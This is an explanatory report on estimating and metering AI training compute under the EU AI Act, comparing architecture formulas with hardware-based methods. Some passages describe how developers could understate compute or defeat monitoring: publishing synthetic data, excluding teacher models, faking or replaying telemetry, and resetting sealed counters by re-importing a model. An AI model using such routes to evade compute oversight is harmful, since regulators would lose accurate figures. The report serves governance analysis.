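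Plant size matters because a monitoring system costs about the same to run whether the stack emits 20,000 tonnes or 2 million. This fits the American exemptions for small units and the Commission's remark about smaller operators, but it doesn't explain why so many large European plants calculate their emissions. In 2024, 567 installations emitted more than 500,000 tonnes each, and only 234 installations of any size measured carbon dioxide. Even if all 234 were among those 567, the other 333, or 59%, would have used other methods. These operators could probably afford monitors, but good fuel records already give them an accurate figure.

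The need for hourly data is a reason to measure emissions at the stack only where fuel use is hard to meter. Part 75 requires hourly figures, which gas and oil units can calculate using a meter on the fuel pipe. Hourly coal use is harder to track because deliveries and stockpile surveys show how much a plant burned over weeks or months. Part 98 and the EU ETS require only annual carbon dioxide totals from operators that calculate.

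## Calculating training compute from the model and its data

To make an architecture-based estimate for a language model, a developer multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens processed in training, and then by six:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used this formula to compare models of very different sizes, and the European Commission gives it in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

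### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model consists mostly of layers that turn one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one, and the weights are the model's parameters. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million parameters. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running total, so the forward pass takes two operations per parameter.

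In the backward pass, the computer calculates how the error would change with each of a layer's parameters and with each of its inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations again takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter for each token. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing per token, because the computer does it only once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens.

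Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

which is nearly four times the AI Act's higher threshold. Meta's own figure, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is 3.8 × 10^25.

The result depends on counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the research group does so in its database of AI models because chip makers usually state peak speeds that way. Some papers count the pair as one operation, which would halve Llama 3.1's figure to 1.9 × 10^25 and make a model with a true figure of 1.5 × 10^25 appear to be below the threshold.

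Some parameters form a table in which the computer looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, which involves no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their parameter counts, while the Commission's formula uses the total. The difference is negligible for a large model. But if the table holds a fifth of a small model's parameters, including it makes the compute estimate 25% too high, unless the model uses the same table again to produce its output.

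### Long passages and the cost of attention

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same passage. This work has no parameters of its own and grows with the length of the passage. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, derives the extra operations per token as

6 × layers × width × passage length

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token as it passes from layer to layer. In a standard design, the number of parameters is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the attention work by the work the formula counts therefore gives a simple ratio:

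passage length ÷ (12 × width)

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. Meta trained it mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, for which attention adds about 4%. For the longest passages, about 131,000 tokens, it adds 67%. According to Erben and colleagues, these made up only about 5% of training, so the average addition is

0.95 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 67% = 7.3%

This raises the total to 4.07 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues' detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25, so attention accounts for essentially the whole gap between the two published figures. The gap is well within the 30% error the Commission accepts. For a model as wide as Llama, attention alone would exceed 30% only if the average passage were longer than about 59,000 tokens.

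Researchers count attention compute differently. A model that predicts the next token compares each token only with earlier ones, which halves the number of comparisons. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes that some well-known papers use twice Kaplan and colleagues' figure for attention.

Such choices can move a model's estimated compute across a threshold. Qwen2.5-32B has 32 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher figure may count attention compute as if every training passage had the maximum length the model accepts, which would explain a gap of about this size.

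The Commission says its formula suits only large models, but its test for "large" is far too loose. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model's width with one-twelfth of the passage length, whereas the guidelines compare the number of parameters with that figure. If a developer trains a small model with a width of 1,024 on passages of 32,768 tokens, attention adds 2.7 times the compute that the formula counts, so the formula gives only 27% of the total. The model would still count as large under the Commission's test, because every modern language model has significantly more than about 2,700 parameters, which is one-twelfth of the passage length.

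### Active parameters and repeated text

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do not process that token, so a developer should count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) does this in its comparison of open models.

Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Calculating from the active parameters gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the higher threshold.

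A developer may also freeze part of a model and train only the rest. The computer still passes the error back through the frozen part, but it does not calculate changes to its parameters. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for each frozen parameter instead of six.

A token counts toward training compute each time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's examples has 2.6 billion parameters and a data set of only 61 billion tokens, but its developer trained it on that data 164 times. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and put it above the threshold for general-purpose models. Counting each token only once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

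### Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to questions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it after the main training run, for example to improve mathematical reasoning. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that AI companies are now focusing on expanding it.

Generating an answer takes only forward passes, which use two operations per parameter per token. Training on the answer takes another six. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore counts eight operations per parameter for each token the model generates and then trains on.

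Many developers add further passes. They may run each answer through a frozen earlier copy of the model, called a reference model, to keep the new version from changing too much. They may also run the answer through the current model again to record how likely that model was to write it.

Papers differ on which passes to count, even for the same method. One popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to each question and compares their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten operations per parameter per token: two for generating the answers, two for running the reference model and six for training. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) adds a pass through the current model, for a total of twelve. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts eight, because it includes the reference model but does not count generating the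 answers separately. The highest figure is 50% above the lowest, which is more than the Commission's margin of error.

The difference can be much larger if the developer discards many answers. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes the training of a model with 8.19 billion parameters. When all the answers to a question received the same score, the researchers dropped them, because the scores didn't show which answer was better. Generation took 89% of the compute and training took 11%, so a developer that applied the formula only to the training tokens would have missed 89% of the total. Since generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, the model must have processed about 24 tokens in generation for every token it trained on.

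AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an older and more extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the training would have captured less than 0.2% of the total.

### What the Commission includes

As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, the generation of private synthetic data, and the training of any existing models whose parameters are built into the new one. Every operation counts equally, whether the chip used 32 bits or 8 to store each number.

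The guidelines give the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts. If one model both writes the samples and trains on them, and they are equally long, the number of operations per parameter for each token of sample length is

100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260

Training alone would take 60 operations per parameter. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also counts the compute used for rejected attempts in this way. If a separate model ten times as large generated the samples, the total would be 2,060 operations per parameter of the smaller model, nearly all of them in the larger one.

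This rule can determine whether a model passes the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then uses the model to generate 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it on the best 1.5 trillion, which takes another 0.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, or 8.7 × 10^24 if the generation isn't counted.

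Under the narrower definition for the 10^23 threshold, the figure in the Commission's example would probably be 60.

### What the Commission excludes

The guidelines list several kinds of compute that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what people learn from them
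- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory, which a counter on the chip would register

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. But this exclusion would let a developer reduce the count in the example from 260 to 60 by publishing the samples.

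The compute estimate for a distilled model can depend heavily on whether it includes the teacher, the larger model that the distilled model learned from. *Scaling with Collapse* puts the training of Google's Gemma 3 12B at 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the teacher's forward passes raises this to 2.46 × 10^24, and then adding the teacher's own training raises it to 5.80 × 10^24, more than four times the first figure.

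The Commission excludes the teacher's training but does not say whether the teacher's forward passes count. They probably do, since they help determine how the student's parameters change. They can also use the most compute. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) counts one training pass and two forward passes for the student, plus one forward pass for the teacher. For each token, that is ten operations per student parameter and two per teacher parameter. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, it accounts for two-thirds of the compute.

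Research and experiments are probably the largest exclusion. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training of released models accounted for about 10% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of operations may be smaller than their share of spending. The spending outside final training also includes synthetic data, some of which the Commission would count.

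### Where researchers would draw the line differently

Erben and colleagues would count compute only if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training other models. They would count reinforcement learning, because the model writes new answers as it changes, but not the compute used to generate a reusable synthetic data set, even if the developer keeps the data private. In the example of 100 samples, they would count 60 operations instead of 260 if other developers could train on the same samples.

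They argue that a company should not get a higher figure for generating data itself than for acquiring the same data elsewhere. An auditor would also struggle to tell which parts of a data set are synthetic. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission's rule is closer to the law.

Their distinction is also hard to apply. Their example is Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. In one stage of its training, the model and several others wrote answers, another model graded them, and the developers trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues would exclude the writing and grading because the answers are reusable, although Tülu wrote some of them. They would include a pass that calculates how likely an earlier version of Tülu was to give each answer. With the training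 itself, this comes to eight operations per parameter for each of about 150 million tokens, or 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 0.001% of the compute used to train the original model.

The two approaches differ more when a developer combines existing models. If it builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission's rule gives at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten amounts, 10^25 FLOP, arguing that combining models does not necessarily create new capabilities. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute.

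They would also let developers leave smaller techniques out of the count if together these use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. That would reduce paperwork, but a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could fall below the threshold if its developer left out 15%.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want developers to count nearly all the compute they use on a project, because each exclusion gives developers a way to understate a model's compute. Their main concern is distillation, since a developer could use most of the compute to train a teacher model and report only what the student used. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

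| Activity | Commission, for 10^25 | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | No | No | Yes |
| Experiments and discarded versions | No | No | Yes |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Yes | Yes | No |

Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that the threshold does not discourage such work. Erben and colleagues object that safety training can also make a model more capable and that the two effects are hard to separate. This is a reasonable objection to exempting training, but a weaker one to exempting tests, which leave the model unchanged.

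Casper and colleagues would also exempt free public resources, except perhaps those the developer released shortly before the project, for example within six months. The Commission could adopt a similar exception to stop developers from publishing synthetic data just to avoid counting it.

The broader approach is harder to apply because a company may use the results of one experiment in five later models, and no formula determines how much of the experiment's compute belongs to each. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas will remain and propose itemised reports in which developers justify what they leave out.

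### Secret inputs and missing phases

Outsiders often cannot use the formula because developers keep the number of parameters or tokens secret. Epoch AI assigns its estimates 90% confidence ranges that depend on how much a developer has disclosed. If the developer has published the necessary details, the range is a factor of 3 either way. It widens to a factor of 10 if Epoch AI has to make more uncertain assumptions, and to about 31 if it has to infer almost everything, as with OpenAI's GPT-4. At that width, the range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 runs from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, so the estimate gives little indication of whether the model passes 10^25.

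The developer knows these numbers, and the Commission can ask for them. But developers may consider a model's structure and the size of its data set more sensitive than how efficiently they use their chips, according to Erben and colleagues.

Even correct parameter and token counts may cover only the main training run. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the main run, although they had to guess the batch size. For the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute went into training after the main run. Omitting this later training would hardly change the estimate for Llama but would make the estimate for R1 about 20% too low.

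A developer can also miss phases of training by relying on the compute counter in its training software. The counter built into VERL, a program for reinforcement learning, covers only the passes that update the model. It leaves out generating the answers and running the reference model, according to *Planner-R1* (2025).

Research papers use their own rules for counting compute, so a regulator cannot simply adopt their figures. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* states that its estimates omit attention, padding (filler that makes passages equally long), repeated calculations, evaluations, unused answers and work lost in restarts. The Commission also excludes repeated calculations and evaluations, but it would count unused answers for a model near 10^25 FLOP. Its guidelines do not mention padding or lost work.

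### Techniques that do not fit the formula

The factor of 6 assumes that each parameter is used in an ordinary multiplication and addition. Some experimental models, such as BitNet, restrict most parameters to a few simple values, so the chip can replace the multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could lower the factor to as little as 0.16. They base this on BitNet's additions using about 38 times less energy than the usual multiplications and additions.

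But a threshold in FLOP counts operations, not energy. Removing every multiplication but keeping the additions would lower the factor only to 3. It could fall further if the chip adds whole numbers, because the AI Act defines FLOP as operations involving floating-point numbers, but Epoch AI includes whole-number operations for some older models.

The formula also leaves out compute that a model uses after training. A model can often give better answers if it generates a long chain of reasoning first, or writes several answers and picks the best. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 50,000 tokens to answer a question instead of 500, the compute for that answer rises from 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP, while its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing laws and policies with compute thresholds and found none that imposes duties based on compute used after training.

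## Metering training compute on the hardware

For an architecture-based estimate, a developer has to list every phase of training and know how many tokens the model processed in each. A hardware-based estimate is based on chip use, so it also includes work the developer forgot to list. Records of that use range from bills for chip-hours to readings from counters and power sensors, and engineers have proposed sealed devices that would count operations on the chip itself.

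### Chip-hours and the hardware formula

The European Commission gives this formula for the hardware-based approach:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved on average. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

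One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters. Its developer stated that training took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the formula gives

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

which the guidelines round down to 6.5 × 10^23.

The chip-hours in this example come from a record, but the 50% utilisation is an assumption. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, which would put the result between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23. The 50% may be optimistic. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia report that training on a group of the company's own clusters averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks, below the healthy range of 35 to 50%.

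Running time alone is not enough to work out how many operations a chip performed. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) timed parts of image-recognition models on a single chip and found that parts with the same number of operations took different times, because the chip could do more of the work in parallel for some than for others.

### Which peak speed to use

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. An H100 has 132 processors, each of which can perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these gives a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, the peak is twice as high.

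Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are double the ordinary "dense" ones. They apply only if half the parameters in each small group are zero, so that the chip can skip them. The choice of speed changes the result for the Commission's example as follows:

| Peak speed | Trillion FLOP/s | Result for 370,000 hours at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 6.6 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,978 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
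| 16-bit, sparse | 1,978 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,956 | 2.6 × 10^24 |

The Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer that trains in 8-bit format should use the chip's peak 8-bit speed and measure utilisation against that same peak. If a chip performs 495 trillion 8-bit operations a second, it is running at 25% of its 8-bit peak, or 50% of its 16-bit peak. Multiplying either peak by its own percentage gives the right answer, but multiplying the 8-bit peak by 50% doubles it, and multiplying the 16-bit peak by 25% halves it.

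Many training runs mix formats. If 60% of the operations use 8 bits and 40% use 16, the effective peak is

1/(0.6/1,978 + 0.4/989) = 1,413 trillion FLOP/s

Pedersen and colleagues used this kind of average for a model trained in three formats. Calculating it requires knowing how many operations used each format, which a record of chip-hours does not show. When models in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

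### Two meanings of utilisation

Monitoring software for AI chips usually displays "GPU utilisation" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip). This is the percentage of time the chip was doing anything at all, including waiting for data from its memory. The formula instead needs the chip's actual speed as a share of its peak speed.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports both GPU utilisation and the share of peak speed achieved on six types of chip. When the chips processed 128 passages at a time, they achieved 28 to 44% of their peak speed, while GPU utilisation was around 90% on the Nvidia chips. On the one AMD chip, utilisation was always 100%, however little work the chip did.

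The European Commission's guidelines define U as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" without mentioning this other meaning. If a developer used the figure from its monitoring software, say 93%, the Commission's example would come to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost double its original result.

Developers often report model FLOP utilisation (MFU) instead, which does refer to peak speed. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the number of operations per token, taken from the model formula, then divide by the peak speed. A hardware-based estimate that uses MFU therefore depends partly on the model formula.

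### What cloud providers know

Many developers rent their chips, and cloud companies usually bill them by the number of chips and the hours of use (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*). The bill gives a regulator a record from a company other than the developer, much as a coal supplier's invoice does. According to Erben and colleagues, the cloud company also knows how the chips were connected. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is probably training a large model.

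A rental bill sets an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used. For example, 2,000 H100s rented for 50 days can perform at most 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision, so that rental alone could not take a model past the 10^25 FLOP threshold. At 8-bit precision the limit is 1.7 × 10^25, so the bill alone would not rule out passing the threshold. A bill can never prove that a model passed it, because the customer may have left the chips idle or used them for something else.

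Cloud bills also leave out chips the developer owns and chips it rents elsewhere. If a developer pays another company to generate training data with a model available only over the internet, neither its chip logs nor its cloud bill will show how much compute that took. Some cloud companies develop AI models themselves, so their bills are not outside records. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for data to support their figures.

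Detailed logs are hard to submit for very large runs because chips drop out and return throughout the run. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues would let developers report only the average number of chips, average utilisation and total running time.

### Counters on the chip

Counters inside the chip can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one. AI chips do nearly all their matrix multiplication in specialised circuits called tensor cores. Nvidia's chips record the share of clock cycles in which these circuits are active. Pedersen and colleagues combine this with the clock speed, which the chip lowers when it gets hot or draws too much power:

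utilisation = active share of cycles × actual clock speed/maximum clock speed

If the tensor cores of an H100 are active in 40% of cycles and the clock runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second instead of 1.83 billion, utilisation is 33%, or about 324 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit training.

The company that runs the cluster can collect these readings without slowing the chips or changing the training software. But the counter records busy cycles, not operations. The same 33% means 648 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit training, so converting a reading to FLOP/s still requires knowing the number format. The readings are also recorded by chip, not by model. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) stresses that analysts must first match every reading to the record of the job running at the time.

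Sampling adds little error. The chip averages its tensor-core activity over periods of up to 30 seconds, but it reports its clock speed only at the moment of reading, and that speed can jump by hundreds of megahertz. When Pedersen and colleagues took readings every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the error in utilisation was at most 0.22 percentage points, on a value of about 55%. Over a training run of several months, the error would be negligible.

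Padding slightly inflates the count. The chip splits each matrix into tiles of fixed size and fills any incomplete tile with zeros, which it multiplies like other numbers. If the tiles are 256 numbers wide and the matrix is 4,100 wide, the chip needs 17 tiles and processes a width of 4,352, or 6% more than necessary. For large matrices of convenient sizes, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average excess of 2 to 3% and a maximum of about 9%. The counter also leaves out operations outside the tensor cores, but these are only about 0.2% of the total.

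They also compared the counters with the MFU that training software had reported for 608 jobs on Nvidia's H100s. The average was 25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from the software, but the two figures for the same job differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points. For most groups of jobs on at least 768 chips, the typical difference was 7 to 12% of the reported value, well within the Commission's 30% margin.

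Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported an MFU of 54%, while the counters showed 26%. The software assumed that the model's experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model first shortened these to 512, so the software overstated the operations about threefold. Correcting the arithmetic lowered the software's figure to 18%, which left the counter reading 39% higher for reasons Pedersen and colleagues do not explain. Their conclusion that large differences consistently came from the software's arithmetic and not from the counters is therefore only partly true of this example.

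A profiler, a tool that programmers use to find slow code, can count the operations themselves. *Pagoda* (2025) explains that the total is the number of additions and multiplications, plus two for each combined multiply-and-add, plus the number of tensor-core instructions multiplied by the number of operations each performs.

But this makes the program run far more slowly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the extra running time at 1,200 to 5,300% for one proposed monitoring system based on Nvidia's profiler. At those rates, a 90-day training run would take between 3 and 13 years. A developer could still profile a few training steps and multiply the compute per step by the total number of steps, if the steps were all alike.

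### Why a counter can read a third too high

The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. For a large model, these can take up more memory than the chips have. Many developers therefore discard them and calculate them again when needed, which is known as recomputation or activation checkpointing.

With N parameters and D tokens, the ordinary forward pass takes 2ND operations and the backward pass 4ND. Recomputing all the activations adds another forward pass:

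2ND + 2ND + 4ND = 8ND

The hardware counter registers all 8ND operations, but the European Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, so the legal count is 6ND. For a model with 100 billion parameters (N) trained on 14 trillion tokens (D), the legal count is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, but the counter shows 1.12 × 10^25, which is above it.

Pedersen and colleagues found this effect in a model that generates images and video. The training software reported a utilisation of 26%, but the counters showed 34%. Adding the recomputation raised the software's figure to 33%.

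Engineers call the two figures model FLOP utilisation, which covers only the operations the formula requires, and hardware FLOP utilisation, which covers every operation the chip executed. With full recomputation, hardware utilisation is a third higher than model utilisation. The Commission measures its 30% margin against the reported figure, so a developer that reported 8ND would be off by 25%, which is within the margin but leaves little room for any other error.

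If the developer recomputed every layer, multiplying the reading by three-quarters gives the legal count. But many developers recompute only some layers, and the counter does not show which, so the correction has to be calculated from the training software's settings.

### From electricity to operations

Chips, servers and data centres all have some kind of electricity meter. An analyst converts the measured energy into FLOP by dividing it by the energy used per operation.

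*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server with eight H100s drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts while training a Llama model. If the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, the server performed 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so each operation used about 2.5 × 10^-12 joules. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would use 2.5 × 10^13 joules, or about 7 gigawatt-hours.

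The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the server drew the same power at only 30% utilisation, 7 gigawatt-hours would correspond to about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips use a lot of power even when they do little arithmetic, because moving data and staying switched on take energy. When Enskat and Wiesner had chips process one passage at a time instead of 128, utilisation fell below 1.3%, but power fell only to about 60% of its earlier level. Each operation therefore took at least ten times as much energy.

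When arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it normally is in large training runs, power rises roughly linearly with utilisation. Enskat and Wiesner fitted a separate line for each type of chip, and most of the lines predicted power with an average error of about 8 to 14%. A regulator would have to infer utilisation from power instead, which magnifies the error. On Nvidia's A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts, and the average error was 11%. If the chip draws 300 watts, an 11% error is 33 watts, or about 7 percentage points of utilisation. For a chip whose true utilisation is 40%, the FLOP estimate would be off by about 18%.

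Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of passages processed together) reduced the error in predicting power to about 1%. A regulator would have to get the format and batch size from the developer. The tests used single chips and models with at most 3 billion parameters, so they do not show how well the method works for a cluster.

Analysts who have no power readings usually use the manufacturer's rated maximum instead. Newkirk and colleagues found that this gave errors of 27 to 37% for servers with eight H100s, because even demanding training runs drew no more than 76% of the rated 10.2 kilowatts. A model based on the number of operations per server reduced the error to 11.4%.

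### How accurate the power readings are

Nvidia's chips have built-in power sensors. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the power readings of more than 70 chips and checked those they had physical access to against an external meter. They found errors of about 5%, whereas Nvidia had stated an error of 5 watts. For a chip that draws 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts.

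The A100 and H100 also measured their power only a quarter of the time. In one test on an A100, readings for the same short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of the program the sensor sampled.

Nvidia has since improved the readings. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), its software has been able to show both instantaneous and average power since 2023, with about ten new values a second. Nvidia's monitoring library also includes a counter that adds up the energy a chip has used, and *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) says that Yang and colleagues' work motivated its inclusion. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers this counter because power averaged over one second blurs short bursts of work.

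Over a training run that lasts months, errors from gaps in sampling should average out. Any sensor bias would remain, and it would not cancel across a cluster if all the sensors shared a design fault.

The meter for a whole building is simpler to read, but it includes cooling and other equipment. Operators describe this overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity use divided by what the computers use. With a PUE of 1.2, the meter records 8.4 gigawatt-hours when the servers use 7. An analyst who assumed a PUE of 1.3 would underestimate the servers' use by about 8%. The meter also includes the electricity used by every other job running in the building.

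Developers that run their own data centres have the power bill, but outsiders generally do not. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use energy data to work out how many hours the chips ran, and compare the result with the developer's own figures.

### Separating the work that counts

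A meter records all the computation a chip performs, but only some of it counts under the law. Suppose a cluster's counters show 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over three months. If 1 × 10^24 was used for safety tests that did not change the model and 2 × 10^24 for failed experiments, the legal figure is 9 × 10^24. The counters cannot separate these uses, but the developer can subtract whole jobs if its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, recorded what each one was for.

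Hardware metering doesn't work when two programs share a chip. Erben and colleagues report that chips give a single utilisation figure and cannot divide it between processes. If a chip trains one model while answering users' questions with another, the reading covers both. A developer that needs separate figures has to run the two on separate chips, which may slow communication between them. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against legal definitions of training compute that exclude particular techniques, although they favour some exclusions, such as reusable synthetic data.

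Software can often recognise what type of work a chip is doing from the way the chip behaves. Rahman and Tajdari took nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without slowing the chips. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip, but it wrongly labelled about 3% of other jobs as training.

All these readings pass through software that the chip's operator may control. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that the operator could falsify them or replay old ones, and tests a probe outside the chip that senses its electric current. The researchers recorded an H200 chip in five-second stretches while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The probe's readings distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other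 work with 97% accuracy, even for models the detection program had not seen. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the parameters at the end of each step.

Training and inference also differ in how much power they draw across whole data centres. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training came within about 3% of the available power at its peaks, because thousands of chips work in step, while inference left about 21% unused.

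But the law's 10^25 threshold also covers some work that a sensor would register as inference, such as generating answers during reinforcement learning. In the run that *Divergent Paths* describes, a regulator that counted only the periods that looked like training would have missed 89% of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

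### Counting operations inside a sealed device

Some researchers want to build the meter into the hardware so that the operator cannot alter it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small processor, attached to each AI chip, that monitors the chip's work and signs a certificate stating how many operations went into training a model. An enclosure around the chip and processor would reveal any tampering or respond to it by disabling the chip. The developer could prove its compute figure without disclosing the model's design.

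Counting operations across many chips is hard because the chips constantly exchange results, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, B would send back 3,000. A would then add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

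Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each device to keep a list with a separate count for every chip:

1. The chip restarts with its memory cleared, and its device takes a new identity and sets its count to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another, the device attaches its whole list.
3. The receiving device adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher number for those already on it.
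4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the sum of the list is its operation count.

For a million chips the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

A developer could try to get around this by stopping training halfway, exporting the partly trained model and importing it again as ordinary outside data, so that the count restarts at zero. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the device could refuse data less than a few months old. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months. A developer would then need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting ten times.

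The certificate would still not give the legal figure. The list includes any work that could have influenced the result, so it would cover recomputation and tests run on the same chips. The list might miss samples that a chip generated but never sent on, which the Commission counts. Each device would also need a way to count its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne mention options such as performance counters and power readings, but sealing such a meter against tampering would not make it more accurate.

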